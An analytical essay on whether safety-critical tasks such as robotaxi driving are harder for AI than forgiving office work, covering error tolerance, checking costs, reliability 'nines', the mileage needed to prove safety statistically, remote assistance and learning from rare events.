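# Are safety-critical tasks harder for AI than forgiving ones? Error tolerance, training data and the speed of deployment

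## The claim and its three meanings

AI systems draft reports, write software and answer customers in many offices, while driverless taxis serve only a few cities. Forecasters often explain this gap by the harm a mistake can do, since a car that makes one may kill someone. On this view, *safety-critical tasks*, in which one failure can kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can correct it, are harder for AI than *forgiving tasks*, in which failures do little harm, can be reversed and are noticed in time. If the danger of failure slowed self-driving cars, we can infer little from their long history about how soon AI will take over office work. If something else slowed them, office work may face similar delays.

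If an AI drafts a report with a wrong figure in it, the manager who reads it can correct it in a few minutes. The manager also has time to check, because the draft can wait a day before anyone acts on it. If an AI driving a car misjudges the gap when turning left across oncoming traffic, someone may die, which can't be undone. The turn is also over in seconds, which leaves little time to catch the mistake.

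An ordinary desk job can be less forgiving than it looks, because its errors can take a long time to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this delay as a multiplier on risk. A compiler flags a programming error within milliseconds, but a wrong figure in next year's budget may do damage for months, and whoever signed it off stays liable throughout.

Exposure differs too. Suppose both tasks fail once in 10,000 attempts. A manager who orders one report a week would wait about 190 years for a bad one. The American robotaxi company Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026); if each ride included one such turn, the same failure rate would produce 40 bad turns every week. (A popular chatbot has exposure on that scale as well, but most of its failures cost little.)

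### What "harder" can mean

People who call a task harder for AI may have any of these in mind:

- **Skill.** The task needs abilities that AI systems lack or have only just acquired.
- **Tolerance.** The system can do the task, but the task permits fewer failures than the system makes.
- **Proof.** The system may already be good enough, but showing this costs a lot of time and money.

A task can be hard in one sense and easy in another. Finding a new mathematical proof takes rare skill, but a failed attempt harms nobody. Reading the management fee off a fund's offering document takes very little skill, yet a financial firm can accept almost no errors in it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models, each in three setups, on that task and five other kinds of financial document work. Every model extracted the fixed fields without error. In summaries of real filings,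 about 96% of the scored elements were correct, but no setup met Ahuja's standard for production use, usually because the model's stated confidence was almost no help to a reviewer in finding the wrong statements.

Across all the work, 57 of 72 combinations passed a demonstration, meaning one correct run on one case, but only 32 passed the production bar. Inaccuracy contributed to most of the failures, so a lack of proof was not the only obstacle. The bar also reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and the sample is small. Still, fund summaries are not safety-critical, so the results suggest that other kinds of work can also require expensive proof.

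The left turn is different. Most adults learn it in a few weeks, so it takes only modest skill by human standards, but it tolerates very little error, and proof that a system can do it reliably takes a long time to gather.

The best-known blunt statement of the claim mixes these meanings. *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, considered whether robotaxis or artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come first. It defined AGI as a program that could replace any remote worker and beat the best humans at every important remote task. The post argued that most of what an AGI must do is forgiving, and that a safe robotaxi is "inherently harder" than most of those tasks. Its illustration, however, is about error tolerance. If cars and people were indestructible and simply bounced off each other, the post said, robotaxis would probably exist already, with journeys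 perhaps 20% longer because of all the crashes. The roads and the software are the same in that world and only the harm from collisions is gone, so the difficulty that disappears comes from the low tolerance for error rather than the skill driving requires.

There are two serious arguments for the stronger claim. One is that a low tolerance for error requires a system to handle *rare events* (the "long tail"), situations that each seldom occur but together cause much of the serious harm. Ordinary traffic may need little intelligence while the strange cases need a lot. One commenter on the post wondered whether the long tail of driving contains problems that only a general intelligence could solve. Another replied that a car need only beat typical human drivers, who may crash more often from inattention than from such problems. Settling this disagreement requires data on how much serious harm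 comes from situations that demand understanding, and how much from lapses that a machine would not have.

Error tolerance can also affect how a system learns. A system learns a forgiving task partly by failing at it. The post compared developing robotaxis to training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, under a rule that ends the training run after the tenth lost game. Simulation and recorded driving make up for some of the missing failures, as the post acknowledged. If they don't make up for all of them, high stakes slow learning itself.

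### How many failures a task can bear

*Error tolerance* is the highest failure rate at which using the system is still worthwhile or permitted. The worthwhile part follows from simple bookkeeping. A person does a task for some wage and fails at a rate *h*, and each failure loses an amount *L*. The person's full cost per task is therefore the wage plus *h* × *L*. An AI does the same task more cheaply, saving *s*. Someone then spends *v* on checking its output: this is the *checking cost*, the time and money needed to find out whether the output is right before it does harm. The AI still fails at a rate *p*. Its full cost is the wage, minus *s*, plus *v*, plus *p* × *L*. Setting the two costs side by side, the wage drops out, and the AI pays when

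*p* < *h* + (*s* − *v*) / *L*

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model of the choice between doing a task yourself and handing it to an AI. The model reduces to this inequality if *L* includes both the harm done and the benefit forgone, *v* includes redoing whatever the check finds wrong, and *p* covers only failures that get past the check.

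Suppose the net saving, *s* − *v*, is $5 per task. If a failed report costs $50, the tolerance is *h* + 10%, so when a person gets one report in twenty wrong, an AI that gets almost three in twenty wrong is still worth using. If a failure costs $10 million, the tolerance is only *h* + 0.00005%, or one extra failure in two million tasks.

So as the loss from a failure grows, the failure rate that an AI must reach approaches the human rate, not zero. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) make the same point about firms in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, arguing that what counts is the AI's accuracy relative to the human process it would replace. At high stakes, the difference in cost between the AI and a person also matters little. With $10 million at risk, an AI whose failure rate is one in a million lower than a person's avoids $10 in expected losses per task, even if it is no cheaper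 to run. Matching people can still be hard, because they fail very rarely at some tasks.

The formula assumes that a failure brings the same loss whether a person or software causes it, but courts, regulators and the public may treat the two differently. If an operator loses ten times as much from a death caused by software as from one caused by an employee, the acceptable failure rate for software falls to about a tenth of the human rate. *AGI is easier than robotaxis* made a similar assumption, that robotaxi companies work under the constraint that a death never happens, or happens only once or twice. A commenter there guessed that self-driving cars already drove better than most people in most conditions, but thought they would have to be near-perfect before anyone switched to them. Incentives can also lead to too little caution. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers who bear less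 of the loss than their employer does will rationally delegate too much and check too little.

People tend to overlook *v*, the effort of checking. Hasan and colleagues cite legal scholars who graded AI answers on patent law and found that careful review took them longer than writing the answers would have. In that case *v* exceeds *s*, so the AI is worth using only if it fails less often than the expert. Ahuja measured how much of *v* depends on design. If a tool states no confidence, the reviewer has no reason to skip anything and must read 100% of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and in 17 of 20 setups the remaining errors stayed within 1%.

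Huang and colleagues also give figures for one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. By that standard, the clinician got 55.3% of cases wrong alone and 60.5% wrong with the AI's output, but saved about 56 seconds per case with the AI. Using it is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong reading is worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time, which is hard to believe when the error is a missed diagnosis. The difference in accuracy amounts to two X-rays, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is almost no evidence about radiology.

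Checking an AI's work is very expensive in driving, because nobody can review a left turn before the car makes it. The only way to check in time is to have a person in the seat watching for the whole trip, and that person costs as much as a driver.

### Nines, and who is driving

Engineers count reliability in *nines*. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, so each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. The count needs a unit, because a *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour or a task. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview of October 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. That is better than five nines per mile, but only about 86% per year, which is less than one nine. (The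 two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, so they are rough at best.) Patel added that a coding agent produces work so constantly that it would reach its own "seven years" of output in much less calendar time.

Researchers often measure a model's skill at office work by its *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. At a 50% success rate, the model fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure measures skill but gives very little information about nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on).

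With cars, it matters who is responsible for the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE, sorts vehicles into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The lower levels are *driver assistance*, in which software steers and brakes while a human must watch and take over when needed. SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), printed the rule for these features as "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for private owners is driver assistance, despite its name. *Driverless operation* means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for control. Waymo calls such miles rider-only.

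Driverless cars still rely on remote human support. In *remote assistance*, a person outside the vehicle responds to its requests or suggests a path. In *remote driving*, that person takes over the whole driving task, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains. Waymo says it uses only assistance, in which the car requests help, an agent replies, and the car may reject the advice. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes an exception: a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide employ people who can drive the cars remotely, and Tesla told a US senator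 that its remote staff may do so at up to 10 miles per hour.

That answer appears in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help. They also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that we should judge whether the car and assistant together are acceptably safe. That seems right. The failure rate *p* is that of the pair, and the assistant's wages reduce the saving.

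### Who holds what

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that a high cost of failure "definitely increases the timelines". After a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought the product was close. But in his experience, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the last. He said production software has the same property, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions. He also named expensive vehicles, law, insurance and hidden remote staff as factors, though he said he was guessing about the specifics at Waymo.

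A rival intuition is that robotaxis are scarce because AI lacks the skill to drive. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a general AI should master a narrow ability like driving early, so the scarcity of robotaxis counts against the idea that general AI is near. One reply rejected the premise because its writer could hail a robotaxi, as could people in Phoenix, Beijing or Wuhan. It called the barriers to wider rollout "political and regulatory, not technological". This is the third position, that proof, cost and rules hold driving back more than a lack of skill does.

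These views predict different things. If skill is the obstacle, driverless cars should improve roughly in step with AI in general. If low tolerance for error is the obstacle, much the same software should spread years earlier wherever a human is ready to catch its mistakes. If rules are the obstacle, rollout should vary more between jurisdictions than between different companies' software.

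## Statistical theory: how rare failures must be, and how much testing shows it

When a failure can kill someone, an AI has to fail about as rarely as the people it replaces, so the standard for self-driving cars depends on how rarely human drivers fail. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a widely read LessWrong post, tried to estimate this. It also offered an explanation for why self-driving cars seemed stuck while language models and image generators improved so fast, which was that researchers grade models on their average performance, whereas a car has to match people's worst-case performance.

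The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. The best models at the time read the handwritten digits in MNIST, an easy standard test, with about 99.9% accuracy. Redwood Research, a group studying worst-case performance, got about 99.997% from its text-generation models. The post gives the human figure as 99.999999999%, but one error in 10 billion is 99.99999999%, which has one fewer nine. Its figures for airline pilots and military firearms contain the same extra nine. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because even with the corrected figure, a driver fails about 300,000 times less often than Redwood's models.

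### What the ten nines measure

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a bigger problem, because nobody counted them. With one decision per mile, the same death rate gives eight nines, and with 10,000 it gives twelve. The post calls its numbers rough estimates and claims only that humans are many orders of magnitude ahead however you calculate it, but some of those orders of magnitude depend on what counts as a decision.

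Several replies disputed the comparison. One commenter, ArthurB, pointed out that drivers make many small decisions per mile, not 100 life-or-death ones, and can correct most mistakes with the next decision. Another had read that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. If that is roughly right, people err fairly often and recover well, rather than making decisions with ten nines of reliability.

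One commenter gave the engineers who design roads and vehicles some of the credit for drivers' safety record, and the data support this. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, attributes much of the fall to better vehicle design. Other people's mistakes matter too, since a drunk driver can kill a careful one. The ten nines therefore describe drivers, cars, roads and other road users together. A driverless car has the same airbags and uses the same roads, so its software does not have to achieve all ten nines by itself.

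It may not get the full benefit, though. One reply noted that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make. Another gave the example of steering wheels, saying that drivers who tested joysticks steered more precisely but crashed more because they could easily make an extreme movement by accident. Software makes different mistakes, and protections designed for human error may not catch them.

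Ivan Vendrov, also in the comments, thought it unfair to compare reading digits with avoiding catastrophe. A driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. Vendrov guessed that existing digit-readers could reach six or seven nines in a similar way, by answering "I don't know" on the most confusing 0.2% of images. Another commenter doubted that this would carry over easily to harder tasks. Waymo's cars do something similar when they ask a remote agent for help.

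ArthurB also objected that the average driver is a poor target because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Douglas_Knight replied that the average is the right target if robots replace everyone, and that a robotaxi should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. The choice between these targets makes little difference. In the official figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Eliminating all of those crashes would only about halve the death rate, an improvement of about a third of a nine.

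The estimate per decision is therefore weak, but the death rate per mile doesn't depend on a guess about decisions, and it is very low. alyssavance's complaint about testing also still holds. The writer gwern objected that 99.9% on MNIST is practically perfect, because many of the remaining images are ambiguous or mislabelled. alyssavance replied that 99.9% is practically perfect for some tasks but nowhere near enough for others, such as operating heavy machinery, and that researchers design most of their models and tests for the first kind.

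Her examples show that work can have a demanding standard without being dangerous. She estimated that McDonald's staff racially abuse a customer about once in 2.5 billion servings. When she worked on AI for the chain's drive-throughs, the developers did not let the language model generate any text, and people approved every spoken line in advance.

### Failures per what?

The comparison between driving and software that Patel put to Karpathy also depends on units. Patel's human driver makes a "mistake" every 400,000 miles, or seven years. This presumably means a crash of any kind, since Kalra and Paddock's figures imply one reported crash per 530,000 miles, or one per 260,000 if estimated unreported crashes are included. Deaths are more than 200 times rarer than these mistakes. Karpathy thought software was in some ways "a much harder problem" than driving, because driving is one job among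 thousands and general software engineering has more places where something can go wrong.

To illustrate Patel's remark about speed, suppose a coding system makes serious errors at the same rate per line of code as a programmer, one in every seven years' worth of the programmer's output, but works 100 times as fast. One copy would then make a serious error about every 26 days, and a thousand copies would make about 40 a day. The system would seem much less reliable than the programmer if errors were counted per day instead of per line.

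The right unit depends on what you want to know. A manager deciding whether to replace a programmer should count errors per unit of work, because people writing the same code would have made the same number. A company estimating how soon it will face its first disaster should count errors per day. The total harm also depends on how much extra code people order once code is cheap, which a failure rate per line doesn't measure.

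Speed also makes evidence quicker to collect. A car can gather test miles only as fast as it drives, but those thousand copies would get through 21 years' worth of programming in about two hours. If someone could check all that work, a tester could soon find out whether the copies really do fail only once in seven years' output.

### How long a clean record has to be

Let *r* be the failure rate per mile. The chance that a car drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which for small *r* is very close to *e*^(−*rn*). Suppose a tester wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below *r*. The clean run then has to be so long that a car failing at rate *r* would manage it at most 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so

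*n* = 3.0 / *r*

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

The formula works for any task once we define what counts as one trial. If people get one report in twenty wrong, 60 correct reports in a row show that an AI is at least as good. Classifying all 10,000 MNIST test images correctly would show only that a model's failure rate is below about one in 3,300. If an operation kills one patient in 100, it takes 300 operations without a death to show that a robot surgeon is no worse. For cosmetic surgery, where alyssavance puts the death rate at about one in 300,000, it takes 900,000.

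Both of those operations are safety-critical, but the burden of proof differs by a factor of 3,000. Automated driving is so hard to prove safe because human drivers rarely kill anyone, and high stakes alone would not have this effect. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about robotic surgery, observing that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk where the human activity is itself quite failure-prone.

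A clean run is also the cheapest possible demonstration, and it only shows that the car is no worse than people. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because deaths vary by chance from year to year and the improvement has to stand out from that variation. For a car whose true death rate is a fraction *A* below the human rate *H*, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

*n* = 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*)

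The 6.2 comes from requiring that a car no better than people pass the test at most 5% of the time, and that a car that really is better by *A* pass 80% of the time. Showing a 20% improvement then takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99, a difference barely large enough to detect. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars.

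Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of failure are:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

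Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the resulting 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly" and questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. Jones is right that the time depends on the size of the fleet, but the required mileage stays the same. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads would also be a product launch, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before launching.

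RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the tradeoff in putting driverless cars on the road before they are as safe as the average human driver. The cars may improve faster and save more lives overall, but they may also cause a crash that turns the public against the whole industry.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google project that became Waymo had test-driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the table, and has probably passed that figure since.

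Waymo's mileage alone doesn't show that its cars are at least as safe as people when it comes to deaths, because the zero-failure formula covers only a run with no failures. A single fatal crash raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, since a mediocre car is more likely to get through a given distance with at most one death than with none. Two fatal crashes raise it to 578 million, and three to 711 million. Waymo also can't restart the count after a death, because even a bad car will eventually go a long way without one.

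The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so the company's figure must too. If the company left out crashes its cars did not cause, it would have to do the same for human drivers. That would lower the human rate, and the company would need more miles to show that its cars match it.

The 1.09 figure may also be the wrong target. It covers every kind of vehicle on every kind of road, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the average. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, so the company compares itself with passenger vehicles on similar streets there. Its headline category is "serious injury or worse", which is more common than death and so easier to measure.

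A large improvement would be much easier to prove than a small one. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the human rate, then by an exact calculation it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower at all. At its present scale, that would take a few years at most. No company could realistically have gathered that much evidence in 2016.

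### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter standard, usually requiring civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this takes three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini defended one failure per billion hours as a goal. At that rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many such systems. But those figures imply only about 100 million hours of flying. Even if the system never failed in that time, the record would show only that its failure rate was below one in 33 million hours, a limit about 30 times higher than the required rate.

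Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper of the same year, uses an even stricter target: one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy being tested, the first failure would take over a million years to appear, on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

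Engineers also fix software when it fails, and they can use the pattern of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first six bugs. On the line they fitted to these data, each bug removed cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, reaching the target failure rate would require removing 23 bugs, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years.

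Littlewood and Strigini explained why the waits between failures grow so long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers remove those first, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

In Karpathy's "march of nines", each nine takes the same amount of work, and he thought Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. In the NASA example, each nine also takes roughly the same amount of repair, between one and two bugs, but finding those bugs takes ten times as much running as it did for the previous nine. If that holds for cars, the work per nine stays constant only as long as the company can keep multiplying its miles, by adding cars or by simulating them.

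Strigini restated the 1993 argument in December 2025, in a message that Jones quoted. He agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but thought their question somewhat artificial, because nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Engineers begin with some confidence in the car, and the driving adds to it. For airliners, he recalled, the flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had.

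As a simplified example, suppose engineers give even odds to an aircraft system failing once in a billion hours or once in ten million. After 10,000 hours of test flying without a failure, their confidence in the lower rate rises from 50% to 50.02%. Driving can provide much more relevant evidence about cars. Suppose a company's cars have either the same death rate as human drivers or a tenth of it, and they drive 275 million miles without a death. Someone who began 50% confident in the lower rate would become 94% confident, while someone who began at 10% would reach 62%. The two would still disagree, and more documents about how the company built the cars might do more to resolve the disagreement than another year of driving.

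### Ways round the problem

The easiest way to reduce the miles needed is to count events more common than deaths. With injuries, the required event-free distance falls from 275 million miles to 3.9 million. Even showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles, which Waymo has driven. This is why Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers concern injuries and airbag deployments.

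But injuries are a guide to deaths only if software and people cause the same number of injuries per death. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death. A car that caused 80% fewer injuries would still kill as many people if its injuries were five times as likely to be fatal. One commenter on alyssavance's post had a similar worry, that a machine could do better than people on average but much worse in strange situations. The commenter also guessed that humans have more near-misses. Records of the minor harm human drivers cause are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that police reports miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, and Waymo uses a later estimate of 32% for injury crashes.

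Simulation is another option, since a computer can run a billion virtual miles without hurting anyone. Kalra and Paddock recommended it, along with staged tests of difficult scenarios, but warned that even these might not establish a car's safety before its release. The difficulty is that test inputs must match real use statistically to predict how often a program will fail, a requirement Littlewood and Strigini set out for software tests. A simulator would have to contain every dangerous situation at its true frequency, including the ones nobody has thought of, so simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing how rare they are.

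Testers can also try to run the real software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how much time this would save if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would still need over a million years of testing to meet their target. A system that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years, and one that handles one input a month would need 16 days. They considered even these estimates optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and someone has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

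That result favours office work, because an AI that writes a monthly report has a very slow "input rate". Testers can run it on a thousand past months in a row and cover more than 80 years of operation in a short time. The limit is again the effort of checking, which is small where a correct answer already exists but not where an expert has to judge each report.

*Redundancy* means having several systems do the same job and outvote one that fails. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers can calculate that rate from each version's failure rate, which they can measure, so they don't have to test for such rare failures directly. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one run per second, independent versions would have about a one in 100 million chance of failure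 over an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything up to about 1%.

It is often reasonable to assume that separate pieces of hardware fail independently, but a well-known experiment found that this was not true of software. Butler and Finelli recount that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later experiments found the same. People writing to the same specification seem to make errors in the same places. To show that highly reliable versions fail independently, testers would have to watch for joint failures for as long as it would take to test the whole system. Redundancy may therefore make a system safer without making its safety any easier to prove. The same caution should apply to using one AI model to check another, particularly if they learned from similar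 data.

### Safety cases

Since no single method is enough, companies and regulators combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might include the design, simulations, road tests, an analysis of what could go wrong and a plan for when something does. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the use must be stated precisely because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and its crash statistics to confirm that judgment afterward.

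This is surely better than relying on miles alone, but the argument is only as strong as its least certain step. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence raises the level of reliability one can justify, though not far enough for the strictest requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In his talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini said that the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong", and added that he was not talking about wickedness. If one safety case in a hundred contains a serious mistake, a regulator who reads that the chance of disaster is one in a billion should worry mostly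 about the chance of such a mistake.

Regulators license airliners on evidence that falls short of statistically proving the stated failure rate, then monitor them in service. A society that accepts this for aircraft could accept it for cars, so the impossibility of full proof in advance does not by itself explain a delay in deploying them. Without that proof, regulators have to use judgement, and those in different places may judge differently.

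### Each update reopens the question

All of these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but driverless cars get new software and move to new cities. Strictly speaking, the miles an old version drove are evidence only about that version. Littlewood and Strigini were particularly worried that a fix may introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it could be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

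Suppose a company drives 15 million miles a month and releases new software every month. If only the current version counts, it can never have more than 15 million failure-free miles. That is enough to say the death rate is below one per five million miles, a limit about 18 times the human rate. For injuries, 15 million miles is several times the failure-free distance the formula requires.

Nobody reasons this strictly in practice, nor should they, since most of the software carries over from one version to the next. But it is too generous to assume that all 271.3 million miles apply to the car now on the road. Strigini says that he and his colleagues have since tried to refine the reasoning to allow for changes in a car or its use, and that strong claims remain hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock advised regulating piecemeal too, starting with pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government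 and consumers share the liability, then reviewing the results on a schedule and adjusting the rules.

Office software changes just as often, and its makers face the same question after every update. If they can tolerate failures in one report in twenty, they can answer it by running the 60 reports again.

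## Training data: theory and experiments on rare events

Because serious failures are rare, driverless cars take longer to train as well as to test. Suppose a mattress falls off the truck ahead about once per million miles. A company that wants 1,000 recordings of this has to drive about a billion miles. It can stage this on a closed track, but nobody may stage a fatal crash on a public road to test the software.

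How long it takes to drive a billion miles depends on the company. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million rider-only miles, so at one falling mattress per million miles they would have met about 271. Carscoops reports that Tesla owners drive roughly 29 million miles a day with the company's driver assistance switched on. At that rate they would meet 1,000 mattresses in about five weeks, but they would need more than nine years to meet 1,000 events as rare as a fatal crash, which happens about once per 100 million miles. Falling mattresses are also only one of an unknown number of rare events, and a car has to handle most of them before its failure rate gets close to a person's.

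### Why rare events are hard to learn from

After a rare event is recorded, the software still has to learn from it. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that rarity also weakens the training signal, and consider this the root of the long-tail problem.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. Each training example produces an adjustment, called a gradient, and the training program applies the average over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng divide driving into normal events and critical events, which make up a share ρ of the total. They assume that the adjustments from normal events average out to zero as far as safety is concerned, so only critical events contribute anything useful. Normal events still add noise. If their adjustments are typically as large as those from critical events, including them multiplies the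 variance of the average by at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one event in a million is critical.

A toy model shows how much data this takes. Each example pushes a single number up or down by one step. Critical examples, a fraction ρ of the total, always push it up, and normal examples push it in a random direction. After *n* examples, the critical ones have moved the number up by about ρ*n* steps, while the normal ones have moved it about √*n* steps in either direction. The two movements are the same size when *n* reaches 1/ρ², which is a trillion examples if ρ is one in a million. If someone removes the normal examples first, searching through a million examples is enough.

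So the theorem is mainly an argument for sorting the data. Liu and Feng note that its key assumption is most plausible early in training. Once a network handles ordinary traffic well, data from that traffic probably produces smaller corrections, which would leave less noise.

Sorting the critical data from the rest is difficult, though. The critical set must include near-misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn what works and what fails. Much of a crash recording may be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until another driver makes a bad move. Most research on unbalanced data deals with categories up to about 100 times rarer than the common ones, whereas Liu and Feng put the ratio in driving at around a million to one.

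*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) warned that extremely unlikely cases produce noisy gradients and could lead to bad driving. It proposed letting the network learn only part of the job and imposing fixed safety constraints on the rest. Waymo does something similar. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate system in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

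A harmless event that occurs once in a million cases is just as hard to learn as an equally rare dangerous one. Liu and Feng describe the same problem in diagnosing rare diseases. The stakes matter because they determine whether a developer can ignore the event. A developer can't ignore a fatal crash that happens once per million miles, for example, because a car with that record would be about 90 times as deadly as a human driver.

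### The march of nines

Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work, is hard to square with how learning systems usually respond to data. In many experiments, error falls as a power of the number of training examples *N*:

error ∝ *N*^(−*a*)

Each additional nine requires the error to fall to a tenth, so the data must grow by a factor of 10^(1/*a*). That is 100 times as much data if *a* = 0.5 and about 2,150 times as much if *a* = 0.3.

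The work per nine can still stay constant if the supply of data grows exponentially, as Tesla's did for a while. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* reports that owners drove about 6 million miles with driver assistance in 2021 and 80 million the year after. The annual figure rose to 670 million in 2023, passed 2.2 billion a year later and reached 4.25 billion in 2025. The running total grew about 1,200-fold from 2021 to 2025, which adds one and a half nines at *a* = 0.5. But growth in annual mileage slowed from 13-fold between 2021 and 2022 to less than twofold between 2024 and 2025. At 29 million miles a day, another hundredfold increase from 10 billion miles would take 94 years.

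Engineers can also learn more from each mile by searching for the cases their software gets wrong. If each round of fixes removes the same share of the remaining failures, each nine takes the same number of rounds. This is probably what Karpathy had in mind, since he told Patel about "pockets of behavior that need patching". But he was recalling his experience rather than reporting a measurement. His rule is best read as a claim about engineers' effort, not about how many miles a nine takes.

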